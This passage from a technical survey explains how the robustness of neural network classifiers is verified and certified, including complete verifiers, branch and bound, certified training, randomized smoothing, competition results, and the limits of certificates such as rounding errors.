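Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to split neurons into two cases as rarely as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for problems with linear conditions. Reluplex treats the numbers before and after each ReLU as separate variables and first satisfies the linear conditions alone. It then corrects the pairs that break the ReLU rule, one at a time, and splits a neuron only if its pair keeps breaking the rule.

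Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation, passes them through 300 neurons and scores five possible advisories. It recommends the one with the lowest score. With so few inputs, a proof can cover a whole range of situations instead of the neighbourhood of one test input. For example, one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

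Some of the original runs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools have since settled all 186 questions about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds each.

### Why complete verification can take so long

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it. But no known method can find a counterexample, or rule one out, in a reasonable time on every ReLU network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

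Part of the reason is that ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles. One set of problems in the competition consists of such puzzles, each with up to 100 variables that must be true (1) or false (0). The condition "p or q or not r" can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Other neurons can rule out values between 0 and 1, since x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and nobody has found a method that does. Li and colleagues note that approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty in the worst case, because no fast method can guarantee a certified radius of even a fixed fraction of the true one unless all NP-complete problems can be solved fast.

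This result concerns the worst case. How long a particular proof takes depends largely on the number of undecided neurons. A neuron is decided if the sum that enters it keeps the same sign over the whole attack class, because its ReLU then either always passes the sum on unchanged or always gives zero. In the example, both neurons are decided for any budget up to 0.5, since neither sum can then fall below zero. The margin is then 2x₂ + 1.5, so a linear bound is exact without splitting. At a budget of 0.7, both neurons are undecided.

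Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Two give up to four cases, and 50 give up to about a thousand trillion. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) write that the computation needed for complete verification grows exponentially with the number of such neurons. Larger budgets leave more neurons undecided, and so do deeper networks, because their calculated ranges are wider.

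The computation needed to verify a network depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. For example, a number t that always lies between 1 and 3 can be rewritten as 2 + ReLU(t − 2) − ReLU(2 − t), which adds two undecided neurons without changing the output. A program called Relusplitter makes similar changes to whole networks, so that they give the same answers but are harder to verify. Its developers use it to make old test problems difficult again.

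Mixed-integer programming is another complete method. It gives each undecided neuron a variable d that must be either 0 or 1. For the second neuron in the example, with t = x₁ − x₂ and output z, four conditions are enough:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ 2.4d, and z ≤ t + 0.4(1 − d).

The conditions force z to equal t if d is 1 and to be 0 if d is 0. A general-purpose solver can then search through the combinations. If d can also be a fraction, the last two conditions allow exactly the values up to the line 2.4(t + 0.4)/2.8. Linear relaxation is thus the same problem without the requirement that d be a whole number.

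Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use this encoding in a verifier that saves time by grouping similar images. It analyses each image's neighbourhood separately up to a middle layer, where images of the same class have become more alike, and then tries to prove robustness through the remaining layers for several images at once. If the joint proof fails, the solver identifies an image that may not be robust, and the verifier checks that image separately. On small image classifiers, this reduced the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5, although the worst-case time is still exponential.

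### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now combine splitting with fast linear bounds, a procedure called branch and bound. Many first run an attack algorithm, because a single counterexample disproves robustness. If the attack fails, the verifier calculates a lower bound for the whole attack class. If the bound is below zero, it splits the problem in two and calculates a bound for each half. It sets aside every piece whose bound is above zero and keeps splitting the others. It stops when no pieces are left to split, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

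The verifier can also split the range of an input. This works well on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, but not on image classifiers, which have thousands. For those, verifiers usually split on neurons, as in the example.

The best-known program of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which processes many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for a multiplier that brings the condition defining each piece into the bound. In the example, one half is defined by x₁ + x₂ being at least zero. The earlier bound, 0.143x₁ + 1.857x₂ + 1.157, has its minimum of −0.1 at (0.3, −0.7), which is outside this half because x₁ + x₂ is −0.4 there. The program can subtract β(x₁ + x₂) for any positive β, and the result is still a valid bound because the subtraction can't raise the expression within this half. With β = 0.143 the bound becomes 1.714x₂ + 1.157,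 and its minimum rises to −0.043. The program searches for the best values of α and β by gradient ascent, so it doesn't have to call a slower solver for every piece.

Further additions reduce the number of pieces. Cutting planes are extra linear conditions that link several neurons at once and exclude combinations that cannot occur. The developers of α,β-CROWN also added a step that removes the parts of a piece that are already known to be safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this step more than halved the total running time on a set of problems about the stability of control systems.

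### Semidefinite bounds

When linear bounds are too loose, verifiers usually split more often. Semidefinite methods are designed to give tighter bounds instead. They start from an exact description of a ReLU with input t and output z, which requires that z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, and z(z − t) = 0, so z is either 0 or t. The method replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these in a table. It then requires the table to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every genuine table of products meets. This preserves relationships between neurons that linear bounds ignore, but the number of variables grows with the square of the number of neurons.

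*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tightens these bounds by describing each neuron with two numbers that are never negative, z and z − t. Their products can't be negative either, so the method can require every entry in the table to be nonnegative. In tests on 100 ReLU networks, the bounds matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases. To save time, the program searches over a much smaller table, but this search can stop at a value above the true minimum, which would not be a valid lower bound. A second calculation therefore has to confirm the result before anyone can rely on it.

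Earlier semidefinite methods solved a separate problem for each rival class, which takes a very long time with 100 classes. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) combine all the rivals in one problem and remove decided neurons from most layers. On a network with 100 classes, they certified 121 of 139 correctly classified images at about 35 minutes per image, while two earlier methods needed 20 hours or more per image. The gain was less consistent with ten classes. On one digit classifier, the new method certified 71 of 100 images and the older ones 56, but on a smaller classifier it certified 25 of 96 and the older ones 41. Even the new method is far too slow to check inputs as they arrive.

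### Training a network to be easy to verify

Li and colleagues report that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for adversarially trained networks, even though complete verifiers show that some of these networks are highly robust. Certified training avoids this problem by including the verifier's bound in the loss, the number that training minimizes.

For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of the right class. In the example, the margin of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20. The worst permitted attack reduces the margin to 0.1, which raises the loss to 0.64. Certified training with intervals replaces the margin with the bound of −0.9, which gives a loss of 1.24. The bound is never higher than the true worst margin, so this loss is at least as high as any that a permitted attack could cause. Reducing it therefore limits the loss under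 every attack in the class.

The bound is a formula in the weights, so training can raise it by the same method it uses to lower an ordinary loss. Suppose training reduces the weight on the second neuron from 1 to 0.6. The interval bound becomes 0 − 0.6 × 2.4 + 1.5 = 0.06, and intervals alone now certify the answer.

Training with loose interval bounds often produces networks with higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds describe the worst attack more accurately. One reason is that interval bounds take little compute, which matters when training has to calculate bounds millions of times. Tighter bounds can also be harder to improve in small steps.

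We can see one reason by adding a constant c to the sum that enters the example's first neuron, so that it becomes x₁ + x₂ + c. When c is slightly above −1, the sum can rise further above zero than it can fall below it, so CROWN uses a slope of 1 and the bound on the margin is about −1.1. When c is slightly below −1, CROWN uses a slope of 0 and the bound is −0.9. A tiny change in c can thus make the bound jump by 0.2, and training follows the slope of the loss, which does not reflect such a jump. The interval bound is −0.9 on both sides of c = −1.

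Using the best slope removes the jump but requires a search at every training step. The bound also depends on the weights in a more complicated way, because the lines in each layer depend on ranges calculated in earlier layers. A network trained with intervals learns weights that make the intervals tighter, which removes part of their disadvantage.

Interval training restricts the network so strongly that its ordinary accuracy drops. Many recent methods therefore combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimizes an adjustable weighted sum of a loss on adversarial examples and a loss from interval bounds. The resulting networks are more accurate, but intervals alone often cannot certify them, so they need a stronger verifier after training.

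A proof can take a long time to complete. In the competition report, Kaulen describes running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It did not finish 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or 5%. The share was 14% for one wide network and 7% for a narrower one trained for the same budget. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can complete the proofs in a reasonable time.

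### How much verifiers can solve

The annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A verifier gets ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. Ladner and colleagues list 13 verifiers for 2026, up from seven in 2025.

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

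SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, provides a useful comparison. It runs one attack algorithm, calculates linear bounds with and without adjusted slopes, and never splits. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. The difference between the two programs varies widely with the type of problem:

| Task | Weights in the network | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
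|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% | 49% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% | 76% |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 100 seconds on average | 100% | 99% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% | 17% |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Simple bounds settle nearly all of the questions about the malware networks, even though these are much larger than the aircraft networks.

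The people who propose the problems also select them, so the 94% does not estimate how often verification succeeds on ordinary networks. For the photographs with 100 classes, they removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. As a result, SuperSimple could not prove any image in this set robust, and its 17% consists entirely of counterexamples. Kaulen chose 60 problems from his six classifiers so that nearly a third were ones α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

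The results also depend on the verifiers being correct, and a verifier can contain bugs or round a number in the wrong direction. The organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. A false counterexample can easily be detected by running the network on it, but a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers, such as the logic puzzles, and others with counterexamples that ordinary attack algorithms are unlikely to find. In the longer term, they want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

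The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the largest LipNeXt. It appeared in only 18 problems, and in some the attacker could change just one pixel. The image transformers were much smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and the ℓ∞ budget was 1/255. To make verification feasible, the proposers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced a standard operation with a simpler one.

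## Proving robustness by random noise, without looking inside the network

Verifiers that calculate bounds have to track the effects of the allowed attacks through every layer, which becomes slow and imprecise in large networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the label that gets the most votes. A small change to the input barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the leading label is far enough ahead, no change within a certain radius can alter the answer.

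### The first proof came from privacy research

Other researchers had already suggested voting over noisy copies as a defence, but without a guarantee. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) supplied one in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a method for publishing facts about a database without exposing any one person's record. It adds randomness to the output, so that changing a single record has little effect on the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

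Let A be a program with random noise in it, and let x and x′ be any two inputs that differ by no more than the attacker's budget. Differential privacy requires that, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + γ,

where β and γ are small positive numbers. Lecuyer and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to the average score of each class, provided that scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.05, and the average scores are 0.80 for "panda" and 0.15 for "gibbon". After any permitted change, "panda" still averages at least (0.80 − 0.05)/e^0.5, or 0.45. "Gibbon" averages at most 0.15 × e^0.5 + 0.05, or 0.30, so the answer stays "panda".

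The noise can be added to the input or after one of the early layers. If it is added after a layer, the designer has to limit how much the layers before it can amplify a change to the input. The layers after the noise need no restrictions, because no further calculation can undo a differential privacy guarantee. This allowed Lecuyer and colleagues to certify answers from Inception, a large Google network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier certified defences had only worked on small networks.

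### The smoothed classifier

The radius derived from privacy theory is valid but smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

They start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and use it to define a new one, g. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

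g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every value in the image gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it typically changes a pixel value by over 80 of the 255 brightness levels. In an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. People can often still recognise the object in such a picture, but an ordinary network, which was not trained on noisy images, often gets it wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images with their correct labels.

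### The worst network that fits the votes

Suppose f gives class A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and the runner-up, B, for a share p_B. The attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, which shifts every noisy copy by δ. We want to know how much of its share A could lose. We know nothing about f except its shares at x, so we have to consider every function with those shares and find the one for which A loses the most.

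Any noisy image z can arise from x or from x + δ, but usually with different probabilities. The worst f answers A on images that are much more likely to arise from x than from x + δ, because A loses most of these votes after the attack. To construct this f, we divide each image's probability of arising from x by its probability of arising from x + δ, then assign images to A from the highest ratio down until A has its share p_A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, implies that no other f with the same share loses more votes.

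For Gaussian noise, the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack δ. The worst f therefore splits the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the problem reduces to one dimension. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard normal random number is below u, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

1. Let t = δᵀ(z − x)/‖δ‖, which is how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio of the probability of z after the attack to its probability before is exp((‖δ‖t − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²), which rises with t.
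2. Among noisy copies of x, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The worst f answers A whenever t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives A exactly the share p_A.
3. Among noisy copies of x + δ, the mean of t is ‖δ‖. A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. The worst f gives B the images with the highest t, so B's share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
5. A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

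R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, σ = 0.5 and a vote of 84% to 16%, the radius is 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. An attack of that size moves the cloud by one standard deviation, which in the worst case reduces A's share from 84% to 50%.

The formula is closely related to the Lipschitz certificate. An attack of size ‖δ‖ changes Φ⁻¹ of any class's vote share by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so this quantity has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any network, even one without special layers.

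The vote shares alone cannot prove a larger radius, because the worst f has exactly those shares and its smoothed output changes just beyond R. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. Suppose the input is a single number and f outputs "no" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "yes" everywhere else. With σ = 1, "yes" gets 55% of the votes at 0 and more at any other input, so g outputs "yes" everywhere and no attack can change its output. But the formula certifies a radius of only 0.12 at 0.

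### A vote of 99,000 to 1,000

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their program runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess which class will win, then on 100,000 new copies to count that class's votes. The second set has to be new because the class may have won the first vote partly by luck.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the leading class gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The true share could be slightly below 99%, so the program uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, here about 0.989. It then assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival, which is the worst case. This makes p_B equal to 1 − p_A, so the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel completely, or 1,000 values by about 9 levels each. The formula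 of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of only about 0.28 for the same votes.

The number of copies limits the radius, even if the vote is unanimous. If all n copies vote for the same class, the lower limit on that class's share at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ. No finite sample can establish that the network gives the same answer on every possible image, even if it does.

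These are the certified radii for σ = 0.5 at 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies | 99% vote for one class | All vote for one class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 1.91 |

A million copies would raise the last figure only to about 2.17. Adding more noise can increase the radius with less computation, since R is proportional to σ, but it also makes the images harder to classify. A σ that is too large lowers p_A, and the smoothed classifier gets more images wrong.

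### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate applies to g, the smoothed classifier that takes the vote, and does not make f any harder to fool. If a company certifies g but saves time by running f once on the original image, the certificate doesn't apply to that answer.

The certificate can also be false, because each time the program runs, it has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing noise so unrepresentative that it reports a radius within which g's answer can change. This has little effect on certified accuracy measured over a test set. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns a certified accuracy of 50% on 500 images into a lower limit of about 49%, with 99.9% confidence.

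The risk is greater if an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and the system draws new noise each time. If one attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Reducing the chance of error per attempt to one in a million makes this much less likely, and lowers the radius in the example by less than 1%.

A system in use can't compute g exactly either, so it answers from a vote. In Cohen and colleagues' method, the system answers only if the gap between the two leading classes is too large to be a plausible result of chance, and otherwise declines to answer. With 100 copies split between two classes and a 0.1% error rate, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. An attacker can make the system decline by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified radius, where g's answer is still the same but the vote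 may be nearly tied.

### Thousands of runs for one answer

A Lipschitz certificate needs one run of the network, while a smoothing certificate usually needs about 100,000. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, the 100,000 runs took 15 seconds for a small photograph and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet.

An answer without a certificate takes much less computation. A vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, and the system gave no answer on 12% of images. That share fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. If developers only want to know how the classifier performs under attack in general, they can run the full certification once on a test set and use small votes afterwards. A system that has to certify each input as it arrives needs the large vote every time.

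The number of runs does not depend on the network's size, though each run takes longer in a larger network. Cohen and colleagues thought it infeasible to reason in any sophisticated way about where a large network's answers change, and saw smoothing as a way to avoid having to. Smoothing requires only a network that classifies noisy images well, which engineers already know how to train.

### Removing the noise before classifying

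Training a network on noisy images takes a lot of computation, and a company may not want to maintain a second version of a classifier that already works. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and put in front of it a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. The program adds noise to each copy of the input, removes as much of it as it can, and classifies the result.

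The proof carries over unchanged because the denoiser and the classifier together form a function from images to classes, and the radius formula holds for any such function. A poor denoiser produces split votes and small radii, but the certificate remains valid.

Attackers had broken earlier defences that also cleaned up images before classifying them. Those defences tried to remove the attacker's change, which an attacker can design to survive the cleaning. Salman and colleagues' denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise added by the defender, which the attacker cannot control.

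The obvious way to train a denoiser is to minimise the difference between its output and the clean image. Salman and colleagues got larger certified radii by also training it to preserve the classifier's answer, although the resulting pictures had strange artefacts. This added training goal normally requires the classifier's weights. When they didn't have the weights, they trained the denoiser with publicly available classifiers instead, and it still worked with the original classifier.

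Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training altogether by using a ready-made diffusion model. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so their developers have already trained them to denoise at many noise levels. The only adjustment is to match the model's step to the noise in the vote. Each step takes as input an image multiplied by √a plus noise of variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step. If the noise in the vote has standard deviation σ, the matching step is the one where σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own scale, a is 0.8, so the program multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, about 0.89, and passes it to the model at that step.

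Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model only once per copy. The usual procedure of many small steps gives sharper pictures, but each step adds fresh noise, which destroys some information about the original. The model fills the gaps with invented details that can turn the object into something else. A single run gives a blurry picture that is usually faithful to the original.

Training at many noise levels also made a better denoiser. On small photographs with σ = 0.5, an unmodified classifier was right 60% of the time when the denoiser had been trained only at that level, and 72% when it had been trained on the full range. But this denoiser is a larger network, and it has to run for every vote. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 small photographs a second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet they reported 1.5 seconds per image and used 10,000 copies, so one certificate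 would take about four hours at that rate.

### Mismatched images and adjustable noise

Even a good denoiser produces images that differ from those the classifier learned from. This mismatch, called covariate shift, makes the correct class lose votes. Carlini and colleagues reduced it by training the classifier briefly on denoised images, but this modifies the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points to errors that build up over several denoising steps and leave the result substantially different from the clean image. But the effect depends on how the steps work. When Carlini and colleagues used a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps, classifiers recognised its images more often than those from a single run, though it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

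*Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation of diffusion denoising to tasks other than classification, and to different noise levels and attacks.

Other refinements change the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a method that searches for the σ that gives the largest certified radius, and another that adds more noise in some directions than in others. The second method certifies a stretched region instead of a ball, which helps if the classifier's output stays the same under larger changes in some directions than in others.

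The proof assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ, so it does not cover a system that chooses σ separately for each input. A system might do this because a clear photograph can tolerate more noise than a difficult one. Suppose it uses σ = 1 for the original image and certifies a radius of 2. The attacker changes the image slightly, and the system now chooses σ = 0.25. The certificate applies only to a vote with σ = 1 on the altered image, and the vote with σ = 0.25 may have a different winner. Methods that vary σ by input therefore also have to control how it changes between neighbouring inputs.

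### Certifying a network that nobody can inspect

Unlike Lipschitz certificates and bound calculations, the radius formula does not use the network's weights. Smoothing requires only the network's predictions, so anyone who can submit images and read the results can produce a certificate.

Salman and colleagues demonstrated this on image recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, none of which disclosed their models. They made 100 copies of each of 100 ImageNet images, added noise with σ = 0.25 to every copy, and denoised the copies before sending them to the services. They used the label with the highest confidence as each service's answer. All four services gave better certified results with a denoiser than without one.

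The certificates were small because queries cost money, which limited the number of noisy copies of each image. At 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote over 100 copies gives a radius of only 1.5σ, or 0.375. With 100,000 copies the radius would be 0.95, but certifying 100 images would take ten million queries to each service.

The guarantee applies only to customers who send their images through the denoiser and use the result of the vote. Anyone who submits an image directly to the service gets the original classifier, which is as easy to fool as before. The votes are also valid only for the classifier that was running when the customer collected them. If the provider replaces that classifier, which it may do without the customer knowing, the customer needs new votes.

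Someone can therefore guarantee a network's robustness using only its answers to queries. The base classifier doesn't have to be a neural network, since Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for any function, including a random one. The same vote count would yield the same certificate for a network with a billion weights or a simple list of rules, so the certificate doesn't show how the classifier reached its answers.

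## The view that a certificate does not make a system secure

In *Position*, Andrew Cullen and three co-authors argue that a certified radius is only the distance within which a network's answer stays the same, though researchers often describe it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. The two descriptions agree if the answer is right and nobody has altered the input. Researchers can usually assume both, because they work with clean test images and know the labels, but a company that runs a network for customers doesn't know whether an input has been altered or what the right answer is.

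Cullen's group do not dispute the proofs, but they complain that terms such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" lead people to expect protection that the proofs don't provide. They call the likely result "security theater".

### Certificates for wrong answers

Suppose a network classifies negative numbers as A and positive numbers as B. An attacker moves an input of class A from −0.3 to 0.25, so the network classifies it as B. Moving the input by another 0.2 or less would not change that classification, so a verifier with a budget of 0.2 certifies it. The certificate is true, but the classification is wrong because the attacker had already moved the input by 0.55.

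The main theorem in *Position* generalises this. Right and wrong answers can both have certificates, so a certificate's existence does not show whether anyone has attacked the input. Cullen's group illustrate the theorem with a classifier that ignores its input, like the network that labels every image "cat". Its one answer has an average score of 0.75 under random noise. If a single rival gets the other 0.25 and the noise has σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives a certified radius of 0.34 for every input. Cullen's group admit the point may seem obvious, but think the way researchers present certificates obscures it.

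A network that classifies photographs well can still issue certificates for wrong labels. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered photographs by more than the size limit set for attacks, but kept them looking natural. Smoothed classifiers mislabelled the altered photographs and certified the wrong labels. One labelled a black swan a hook, with a large certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that these certificates are still technically correct, because they guarantee only that smaller changes would not alter the label.

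Small radii might help a deployer recognise attacked inputs, but the evidence is mixed. Cullen's group think this could work as a rule of thumb, because adversarial examples tend to lie near the point where the answer changes, but they know of no theory that supports it. Ghiasi and colleagues found that on small photographs, the altered images had larger radii on average than the originals at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, the averages were about equal at the lowest noise level, and the altered images had smaller average radii at the two higher ones. But they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

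### Why both theorems can be true

Mangal and colleagues' theorem on certified accuracy relies on a test set with known labels to give a lower limit on a network's average accuracy under attack. The theorem in *Position* concerns a single certificate for an input whose label nobody knows, so the two don't conflict.

Mangal and colleagues also prove a theorem about single inputs, which seems to contradict Cullen's group directly. If a network certifies its answer on x, and the attacker's change is no larger than ε, then x is not an adversarial example. Somebody may have altered x, but the network gave the original input the same answer. If that answer was wrong, it is still wrong. Cullen's group accept that answers stay the same against an attacker with this limit, but they deny that a deployer can count on the limit, which depends on what real attackers do.

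In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, the network classified 900 correctly, and the verifier certified 450 of those answers. Suppose it also certified 30 of the 100 wrong answers. Certified accuracy would still be 45%, because it counts only certified answers that are correct. A deployer without labels would see 480 certificates, of which 450, or 94%, belong to correct answers.

Suppose an attacker alters every image but stays within the budget. By the first theorem, the network still classifies at least 450 images correctly, and none of the 900 images can end up with a certified wrong answer. But the attacker may be able to alter some of the 450 so that the verifier can no longer certify them, and more of the 100 misclassified images so that it certifies the wrong answer. If 200 correct answers remain certified and all 100 wrong answers are certified, only two-thirds of the certified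 answers are right. An attacker who exceeds the budget could in principle make every certified answer wrong.

### What a deployer can infer

A certificate therefore guarantees that no change within the budget, past or future, affects the answer. How likely that answer is to be right depends on the network's accuracy on inputs of this kind. The size of the radius also has to be judged against the dataset. Cullen's group note that a radius of 2 might include all the other inputs in one dataset and none in another.

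They argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a deployer can currently act on. It shows that no guarantee applies, so the system can refer the input to a person, but it is weak evidence of an attack. In the example, 520 of the 1,000 unaltered images had no certificate. If one input in 100 is an attack, and no attacked input gets a certificate, then an input without a certificate has only about a 2% chance of being an attack. If the verifier could certify 95% of unaltered inputs, the chance would be 17%.

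Certificates can also help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that an attack using this information produced changes more than 10% smaller at the median than those of comparable attacks. Smaller changes are harder to notice. The certificates remained true, because every successful change was larger than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential, but this helps only against attackers who can't calculate them, and anyone with the weights of a Lipschitz network can.

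Cullen's group agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they expect certificates to make deployers complacent about other security measures. They offer no study of how users of certified networks behave, though they call for such research. In the meantime, they suggest treating a certificate as one piece of evidence alongside fixed rules, automatic screening and human judgement.

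### Rounding errors in proofs

The objections so far assume that the proof is correct and applies to the network in use. Both assumptions can fail because the mathematics uses exact real numbers, while computers round. Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. It cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 still gives 16,777,216.

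In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether floating-point errors can make a proof false. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. For each classifier, they took 32 images with certified answers and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then searched for adversarial examples within the certified perturbation limit, using five standard ways of running the network.

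The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. In each case, the verifier had certified that no such example existed. A fast method of computing convolutions, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These figures don't show how often ordinary certificates are false, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of robustness. The largest margin their search overcame was about 0.0003. CROWN calculates looser bounds, which gave it a safety margin. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones.

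Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a network at a budget of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because it doesn't guarantee robustness, especially if the attacker can supply the network. A network can multiply its final scores by ten million, which turns a tiny rounding error into a clearly wrong answer. They also built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof of robustness, and found adversarial examples for it under all five ways of running the network.

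Outward rounding is a better remedy. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between them. Some incomplete verifiers already do this. Outward rounding makes the bounds slightly looser, but it prevents rounding errors in the verifier's calculation from producing a false proof about the exact network.

### The network that actually runs

But deployed networks do not run in exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which requires bounds that contain the exact result, from practical soundness, which requires bounds that contain every result the deployed network might produce. They prove that outward rounding can achieve theoretical soundness without practical soundness.

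Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a network adds 512 ones, then 16,777,216, then −16,777,216. In single precision, the total is 512, which is correct. If 16,777,216 comes first, rounding removes each 1 as the program adds it, and the total is 0. A verifier that uses the original order never has to round, so even with outward rounding it computes a total of exactly 512, and its bounds don't include the 0 that another computer might produce.

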